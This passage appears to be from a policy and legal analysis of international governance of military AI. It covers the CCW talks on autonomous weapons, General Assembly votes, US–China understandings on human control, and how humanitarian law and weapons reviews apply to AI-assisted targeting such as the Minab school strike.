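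The fullest account of that bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The wording then weakened step by step:

- **Thursday evening:** The main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
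- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **Friday night:** Treaty supporters tried "protocol" again, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- **Saturday, about 2:00:** The draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
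- **Saturday, 3:30:** "Negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions in the 2:00 draft. Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The words "prohibitions" and "restrictions" come from the CCW's full title, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

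Treaty supporters gave up the binding protocol during Friday night to win over both Russia and the United States, so the United States shares responsibility for its loss. By 2:00 the draft no longer promised a treaty. Løvold mentions only Russian objections after that, so the final changes appear to have been Russia's work.

Other accounts assign blame differently. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia, while a Swiss news summary singles out the United States. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but describes the sequence of drafts in enough detail for other delegates to correct any errors.

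### Failure or progress?

The decision gives the GGE two years to write the instrument. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. The report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The GGE must agree on that recommendation by consensus.

Campaigners regard this as a failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result an "empty agreement" that would draw out discussions for years. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that governments serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

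Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", according to the legal news site Jurist. They argued that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The new task goes further than the old one because the GGE must now produce the instrument itself, not just its elements. The CCW had also been functioning poorly. The parties' entire annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

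The work has moved forward, as the Swiss say, but the campaigners are right that the legal question has not. Since at least 2021, states have avoided deciding whether to negotiate a binding text, and the parties have now put off that decision until 2028 under the same voting rule.

Support for a treaty has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. During the Review Conference, the coalition counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts use different criteria, and the last includes states that were only open to a treaty, so the real growth is probably smaller than the rise from 42 to 98.

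Supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Panama suggested in September that states explore this. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, so the 66 counted in August would have been just enough if all of them had agreed to use Article 8. But the article also requires a conference to adopt any new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start negotiations over Russian or American objections, but either country could still block the adoption of a protocol.

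### China's "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China has called for new rules for years, but its proposals would forbid very little. In April 2018 it said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, then explained that the ban should not cover their development. Its 2022 working paper for the GGE, which sets out its present position, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones.

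An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It can learn from its surroundings and extend its abilities beyond what humans expect.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but remains under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and it can comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

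The list suggests that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Almost no army would want such a weapon, because it could not be switched off and might attack the army's own troops. Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the fourth characteristic alone would usually make such a weapon illegal.

Many realistic weapons fit neither category in China's proposal. Suppose a drone is searching an area for one model of tank when an enemy jams its radio link. The drone isn't unacceptable, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately, but it isn't clearly acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it while the link is jammed. The proposal leaves open what states should do about such weapons, which are the kind the US and Chinese armed forces have most reason to want.

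The proposal still differs from the American and Russian positions, because China accepts in principle that some autonomous weapons need a new legal ban. But the proposal leaves China free to develop nearly everything the PLA is likely to use. A government could take such a position to restrain a dangerous technology, to look responsible while giving up little, or both.

In September 2026 China welcomed the GGE's report and called for a "mutually acceptable mandate" negotiated by consensus. The day before, it had said it favoured new rules for emerging technologies, according to a United Nations transcript. On 29 October it abstained on a General Assembly resolution urging CCW parties to begin negotiations, and in November it joined the consensus on the two-year mandate. Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the text, and Jurist does not list it among the leaders of the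 push for a treaty. Russia and the United States both objected, so China did not need to block anything itself. Much of the bargaining was private, and China may have done more on either side than these accounts show.

### Four votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, so its votes reveal positions that the consensus rule hides in Geneva. Austria and other supporters of new rules have sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These are the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, where every UN member has a seat:

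| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Abstained | Against |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Only the American position changed. In 2026 North Korea, Israel and Belarus also voted against. The number of votes in favour has stayed close to 160, so supporters have kept their majority without winning over the leading military powers.

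The sponsors asked for more over time. In 2023 they mainly wanted the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 they added informal consultations in New York. The 2025 draft, published by the United Nations, noted the Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating a binding treaty, and the 2026 resolution asked CCW parties to move on to negotiations. An American diplomat could therefore have supported the first resolution and opposed the last without changing their view of a treaty.

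A vote in favour is also a weak commitment. In 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution, but campaigners counted only 98 that supported or were open to a binding treaty. The resolution called for an "instrument", so a government that preferred a code of conduct could still vote for it. Japan, for example, said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules but did not think they had to be legally binding.

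### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

The United States has been more willing to make non-binding commitments, at least until recently. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to carry out legal reviews of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They also promise to maintain the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 omitted this.

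Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. Most were American allies and partners, and neither China nor Russia was among them. Much of its content resembles existing Pentagon policy, so the United States had to change little, while China could either follow American rules or stay out.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI, also in February 2023. Each ended with a non-binding text:

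| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 states attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The texts became more specific as the two powers stopped endorsing them. The Call to Action mostly acknowledged that military AI carried risks and that states should discuss them. The Seoul blueprint addressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, among other things. The text from A Coruña, Spain, contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

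Russia has played no part in this series of texts. The Dutch hosts did not invite it to the first summit, which took place a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its absence makes the summits a useful comparison with the CCW, because a Russian veto cannot explain why the United States or China refused to sign.

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. His description of this security dilemma is some of the best evidence from the talks that rivalry discourages rules, but he was talking about Russia as well as China, and about military AI in general. Some delegates also attributed the low number of signatures to strained relations between the United States and Europe.

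### Rivalry, war, a new president or an old dislike

The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons years before the USCC called for a race to AGI in November 2024. In 2018, during Trump's first term, American diplomats opposed negotiating one and argued in a working paper that autonomy could make attacks safer for civilians. The November 2026 paper made the same argument. Biden's diplomats proposed a code of conduct in 2021, and in March 2023 the State Department said that trying to negotiate a binding instrument "is likely to fail", Breaking Defense (2023) reports. It wanted the GGE to first clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons.

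The American position was already negative in 2023 and has hardened since. That year the State Department still allowed that the GGE could develop a formal treaty once it had laid the groundwork. The Biden administration also voted for the General Assembly resolutions and signed the texts of the first two summits. The second Trump administration refused to support the resolutions or sign the text of the summit in Spain.

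The timing alone cannot show why, because between the votes of 2024 and 2025 the United States got a new president, winning an AI race became official policy, and the resolution became more demanding. A vote on another subject helps to separate these causes. On 29 October 2026, the day of the latest vote on autonomous weapons, the First Committee also adopted a resolution against the illegal trade in small arms. According to 日本時事新聞, 178 states voted for it and only the United States voted against. That trade has nothing to do with AGI, so the administration evidently objects to some UN disarmament texts for reasons unrelated to an AI race. Competition with China may still have added to its objections to rules on autonomous weapons.

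Russia's conduct is partly a result of the war in Ukraine. In September its delegation complained of "politicized" statements by observers and traced the problem to 2022 and 2023, when Western delegations were using UN meetings to condemn the invasion. The fight over the European Union's right to speak therefore has more to do with the war than with Russia's views on autonomous weapons. But Russia had opposed binding rules before the invasion, and in September 2026 it still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia is outside the supposed two-state race for AGI, but its armed forces are using drones heavily in Ukraine and would have military reasons to keep their options open.

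Several states outside the US–China race have also resisted. India voted against the 2023 resolution and told the September 2026 meeting that countries live in "different security realities". Türkiye said the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

China's record offers even less evidence that the race changed its position. China abstained four times in four years, and the five characteristics in its 2022 paper closely match a definition it had offered in 2018. The clearest change is that it signed the text from The Hague but refused to sign the one from Seoul. However, signing the Seoul text meant agreeing to more, and China may also have disliked joining a project led by American allies.

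It is hard to say how much a different American policy would have achieved in November, because under the consensus rule Russia alone could have blocked a binding protocol even if the United States had accepted it. American support might still have left Russia more isolated and made a treaty outside the CCW more attractive. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current political climate. He wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, argued that the two countries should lead in making rules. Trump and Xi did reach an understanding of their own in the week of the Review Conference.

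The United States helped to prevent a binding mandate, and rivalry probably gave it one more reason to do so. But none of the three powers used the talks to reject existing humanitarian law, and all accepted a report affirming that it applies to autonomous weapons. This record therefore does not support the broader claim that the race weakens the law.

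## Direct understandings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can also agree on limits directly, without Russia being able to veto them. They first did so on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met during an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Lima, Peru. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that the two presidents jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Three days later, the USCC published its call for a race to AGI.

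### What the Lima statement covers

The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because it had already promised human control over nuclear launches in 2022, along with Britain and France. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published four months before Lima, notes this earlier promise and suggests that it made China reluctant, because Beijing would seem to have been talked into something the Americans had promised long before. China agreed anyway, but it probably gave up little too, since there is no public sign that it planned to let software launch nuclear weapons.

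In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The joint Lima statement is narrower and covers only the decision itself. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, also distinguishes that decision from the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the wider network of sensors, links and headquarters.

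American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. AI could take over much of the monitoring and planning without breaching the Lima statement.

That matters most when a president must decide whether to fire before incoming missiles land, and may have only minutes to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack begins on one day in a million, and that AI warning software never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one. A president who knew this would doubt any single alarm, but one who had been told only that the software never misses an attack might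 not. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because it showed only five. The Lima statement does not require anyone to be able to make such a judgement.

The statement also leaves out software that recommends nuclear targets and all conventional strikes. A conventional attack on a missile base or command bunker could start a nuclear war if the other side mistook it for the beginning of a nuclear attack. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) finds no framework devoted to these problems. It recommends that governments go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and specify how much human control each task needs.

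In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States voted against it and China abstained. These votes do not necessarily mean that either government rejects the principle behind the resolution, since both had accepted human control of the launch decision in the Lima statement a year earlier. But the Lima statement does not cover the other parts of the system, and neither government supported a resolution that did.

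In June 2026, Trump repealed Biden's ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. This removed one of the American rules that put Biden's statement with Xi into practice, but it did not cancel the statement.

### The September 2026 agreement on AI incidents

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Shortly before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

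The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The American version is nearly the same but calls the technology "Super Intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. Neither version defines "incident". It might mean a drone that attacks the wrong ship, a model that escapes from a laboratory, or a cyberattack by criminals using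 AI, and different officials would have to answer the call in each case.

The military memorandum was still unfinished by mid-November. Disagreements inside the American administration had slowed progress, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026). Negotiators were trying to finish it before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

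### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over the CCW's mandate. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a third version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

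The official Chinese account is much vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, although it does list an agreement by the two sides to draw up an action plan for their relationship. It mentions neither military decisions nor any signing of the military memorandum.

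Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the leaders' approaches at Shenzhen and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent, who called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, had reason to present the meeting favourably. But official summaries of summits leave out a lot, so China's silence is not a denial. The two leaders probably discussed human control, and may have left with different ideas of what they had accepted.

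As Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out, neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's versions also differ in scope, since one covers "any" military decision and the others only "major" actions or operations:

| Use of AI | If the rule covers any military decision | If it covers only major actions |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles by itself after a sailor switches it on | Allowed if switching it on counts as involvement | Probably not covered |
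| A drone searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Allowed if choosing the area and model counts | Probably not covered, unless there are many drones |
| An officer approves each of 300 proposed targets in an air campaign | Allowed if a brief approval counts | Covered, and allowed if a brief approval counts |
| Software answers a cyberattack by disabling the attacker's network | Allowed only if designing or activating the software counts | Depends on whether the damage makes it "major" |

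The officer in the third row, spending 20 seconds on each target, would finish in 100 minutes and would have been "involved" in every strike. Directive 3000.09 allows the drone in the second row if it passes senior review. If Bessent meant that a person must approve every attack, Trump has promised something stricter than the Pentagon's rule. If a commander's decision to launch the drone is enough, the armed forces may not have to change anything.

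Neither government has announced any way to check whether a person approved an attack, and an outsider could not tell from the damage.

### Whether the understanding is legally binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states "in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. Neither government has published a written agreement from Shenzhen, so the understanding does not appear to be a treaty under the convention's definition.

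An unwritten agreement may still be binding, because the convention preserves whatever legal force such agreements may have. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to all of Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that this answer bound Norway, although Ihlen had been responding to a specific request about a specific territory.

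A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974, the French president and his ministers publicly declared that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held France to these declarations, although it had signed nothing and received nothing in return. The judges required an intention to be bound, whether the declaration was spoken or written, and they found that intention in France's statements and the circumstances. They also said that courts should interpret declarations narrowly when they limit a state's freedom to act.

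Bessent's interview is a much weaker basis for a legal duty. In a 2006 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the ICJ accepted that ministers other than the foreign minister may bind their state on matters within their own field, but Bessent's field is finance. The ICJ also requires clear and specific terms. France's promise to stop one kind of test met that requirement, because anyone could tell whether France had kept it, but neither "major military actions" nor Xi's "human control" does.

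A closer precedent is the 1986 *Frontier Dispute* case between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told journalists that he would accept a mediation commission's ruling even if it ran the border through Bamako, the Malian capital. The ICJ judges held that the remark did not bind Mali, because the two states could have made a formal agreement instead. Trump and Xi could likewise have signed a text when they met in person.

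If officials did sign a record in Shenzhen, *Qatar v. Bahrain* would be relevant. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to make a legally binding agreement. In 1994 the ICJ held that the minutes were a binding agreement despite his stated intentions, because they listed commitments the governments had accepted and did not merely record a discussion. Signed minutes in which China and the United States each undertook to keep a human in certain decisions might therefore bind them, but minutes recording only that each leader had stressed the importance of human control would not.

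Judging by what the two governments have published, the Shenzhen understanding and the Lima statement are both non-binding commitments. In the Lima statement, the presidents affirmed a "need" but did not undertake to do anything. American practice may also help show whether the Shenzhen understanding is binding, because State Department rules require officials to put a binding oral agreement into writing, and federal law requires the department to report binding agreements to Congress. Even if the understanding were binding, neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so the court could not rule on a breach unless both had consented in some other way.

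### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

Specialists from the two countries have been working on these undefined words for years. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held "track-two" talks, in which experts meet unofficially in the hope of influencing their governments. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each side wrote its own glossary so that the other could see what it meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the two sides had still not agreed on a common glossary. The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use.

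In September 2026, before Xi's visit, experts from both countries put forward more definite proposals, which The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested the following:

- AI must not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack the other side's nuclear command systems.
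- Energy, finance and healthcare systems should have special protection.
- A dedicated hotline should connect the two countries during military AI incidents.
- Both governments should adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

The ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would add a lot to the Lima statement, because such an attack could make a government fear that it was about to lose its nuclear weapons. The ban is also clearer than a rule about "major" actions, since it specifies the target. But it would still let a human order the same attack, and the side under attack might not be able to tell the difference.

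Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, also written by an American and a Chinese author, discusses acceptable uses of AI in national security. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing centre in the track-two talks, supports an American suggestion to start by ranking the risks, and argues that managed competition can coexist with selective cooperation. The ranking might help the governments decide which incidents justify a call. Getting any of this adopted is harder, partly because China handles AI within its arms-control bureaucracy, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it.

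### What crisis communication can do

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them, or provide any means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan instead judges it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that gives rivals a clearer view of each other and could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments have reason to want this because they worry about AI's effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons. China also fears that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

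A hotline avoids much of the trade-off between transparency and security that makes arms control so rare, because a government can report a malfunctioning drone without letting inspectors read its code. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis and long before they agreed to limit their missiles. In 1972 they added rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea.

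A caller may be lying. Suppose an American system breaks into a Chinese military network, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that this was a malfunction or an attack. If Washington would call it a malfunction in either case, the call gives Beijing no reason to change its estimate from 50%. Now suppose the two governments have agreed that the caller will also shut the system down within ten minutes, in a way the other side can observe. If Washington would do so in 90% of real malfunctions but only 20% of attacks, a shutdown raises the probability of a malfunction to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that an agreed procedure for responding to an incident would be more useful than a telephone line alone.

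A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Speed is another problem. Jiang describes a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes this response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A call could stop such an exchange from escalating, but people would probably be too slow to prevent its first rounds.

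### Agreements that leave the law as it was

These understandings are evidence against the strongest version of the third claim, that the race leaves no room for limits on weapons. The two governments affirmed human control of nuclear decisions after American officials had begun restricting China's access to chips. They apparently discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened those restrictions again. Bessent insisted that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military use.

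But the claim is about law, and neither the Lima nor the Shenzhen understanding created any. Both mainly concern things neither government much wanted to do, such as letting software start a nuclear war. Neither clearly restricts targeting software or autonomous drones, which armed forces have more use for. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also helped keep a commitment to a binding treaty out of the CCW's new mandate. A private understanding between two rivals can make a treaty seem less necessary, but it gives other states no right to complain if either power ignores it.

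The understandings could still affect the law later. A shared definition of human control would give negotiators in Geneva wording that both powers had accepted, and rules that each country wrote into its own military orders could eventually help form customary international law. The relevant US document is Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered Hegseth to revise. If the revision required human approval for major attacks, it would be much better evidence of restraint than statements in a CNBC interview.

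## How existing law applies to military AI in use

Humanitarian law applies to AI in war whether or not states agree on a new treaty. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that this law covers every kind of weapon, past, present and future. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have now used AI in major wars, so the rules can be compared with real attacks.

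### What is known about AI in recent wars

The best-documented American case is the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, 28 February 2026, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the company Palantir, combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed which munitions to use.

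Accounts conflict on what general-purpose models do inside Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude for "target identification". The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped to find points of interest but did not directly create targets.

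That first morning, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. American databases still listed the building as military. An analyst had noted the change in 2019, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, nobody planning the attack saw the note because the analyst's system was not connected to theirs.

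AI's role in this mistake is disputed. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that Maven recommended the school as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. CCTV (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, relays American reports that some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the opposing account. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late November.

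In Gaza, Israel has used two systems that suggest targets. Gospel proposes buildings, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted anonymous intelligence officers as saying they had often approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds, although they knew about 10% were wrong. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database that analysts consult.

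In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that can follow a target on their own after a pilot has chosen it and jamming has cut the radio link. There is much less evidence of drones that search for people and attack them without a pilot choosing the target.

| Place | Well established | Alleged, disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | US forces used Maven to prepare strikes, and outdated data listed a school as military | How far staff relied on Maven, and what Claude and other models contributed |
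| Gaza, from 2023 | Israel used software to suggest targets | Approvals in 20 seconds and a 10% error rate |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Drones home in on targets that pilots have chosen | How often drones choose human targets themselves |
| China | The PLA buys AI for targeting | Which systems work, who approves targets and what the legal reviews found |

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China among the countries whose armed forces have made AI part of targeting, but there is no Chinese equivalent of the leaks and inquiries about Minab. The rest of this legal analysis therefore draws mostly on American and Israeli conduct, but this doesn't mean Chinese practice is better.

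### Whether targeting software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons, but it doesn't define these words. Buchan (2026) uses a common definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, under which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that processes information for targeting meets that definition, even if a human makes the final decision. Buchan concludes that Gospel and Lavender need a review, and the same reasoning would apply to Maven. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need one.

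A general-purpose model is harder to classify because the same model can write emails and pick targets. In Buchan's example, a state has no duty to review surveillance software meant only for police work, but must do so once it decides to put the software to military use. This reasoning suggests that an army could let Claude or Grok draft letters without a review but would need one before the model helped to choose targets. The army would have to do this review itself, because a supplier's assurance that the product is lawful is not enough.

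The American rule is narrower, because the Pentagon reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", and only as a matter of policy. Software counts if it is an integral part of the weapon. Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket, decides whether to intercept it and fires, so the whole of it is a weapon system. Maven passes its suggestions to people, who then use separate weapons, so Pentagon lawyers could conclude that it needs no review. Software used in thousands of strikes might then get no legal review, without any breach of American treaty obligations.

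As a party to the Protocol, China is bound by the wider duty, but it has published little about how it complies. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. Most states' neglect of this duty is therefore not a result of a race for AGI.

### Testing software that keeps changing

Buchan argues that a state must repeat its review of a weapon after any material change. A drone needs no new review if engineers make it lighter and more fuel-efficient, but a program that defends the army's own network needs one if they modify it to attack the enemy's. Australia goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

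Retraining makes this distinction difficult to apply to AI. A new version of a model may have the same function as the old one but make different mistakes. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) examines reviews of cyber weapons for guidance, since these weapons also change after an army has adopted them.

To be 95% confident that software mistakes a civilian building for a military one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, reviewers need about 3,000 realistic test cases without a single mistake. Software with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that many only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If the supplier then retrains the model, reviewers can no longer be as confident in the result, and a cautious reviewer would start again. The Pentagon wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so reviewers would have to test about 100 cases a day and check every answer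 against the correct one.

Even a perfect test score would predict performance only in conditions like those of the test. For example, an enemy may alter the appearance of a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. The rush to adopt new models makes the legal duty to review weapons harder to fulfil, because a sound review depends on sound testing.

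Reviewers can approve a system with limits or requirements. Buchan imagines an armed robot vehicle that can tell soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but not in rougher conditions. A reviewer could approve it only for the easier conditions and give commanders a checklist. For targeting software, the reviewer could require the screen to show when someone last checked each building. That would have been more useful in Minab than a test of image recognition, because the mistake came from an old record.

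### Distinction and the duty to verify a target

The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an attack on a school does not automatically breach the principle of distinction. Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that a school is civilian in case of doubt. But if a database lists the building as a naval facility with no sign of uncertainty, an officer may never doubt it.

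The legal question is then whether the attackers did "everything feasible" to verify the target. Two CCW protocols that bind the United States and China define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, considering humanitarian and military needs. A crew that sees a missile launcher preparing to fire may have only seconds to verify the target. The attackers in Minab had far more opportunity to check, because the building could not move and they chose the day of the attack.

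The building could have been checked using public sources. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website, and CCTV reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) alleged in a television documentary that staff had repeatedly warned of outdated records. The DIA's rules required a new check every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that if this is true, commanders should have known that the database could list a civilian building as a target.

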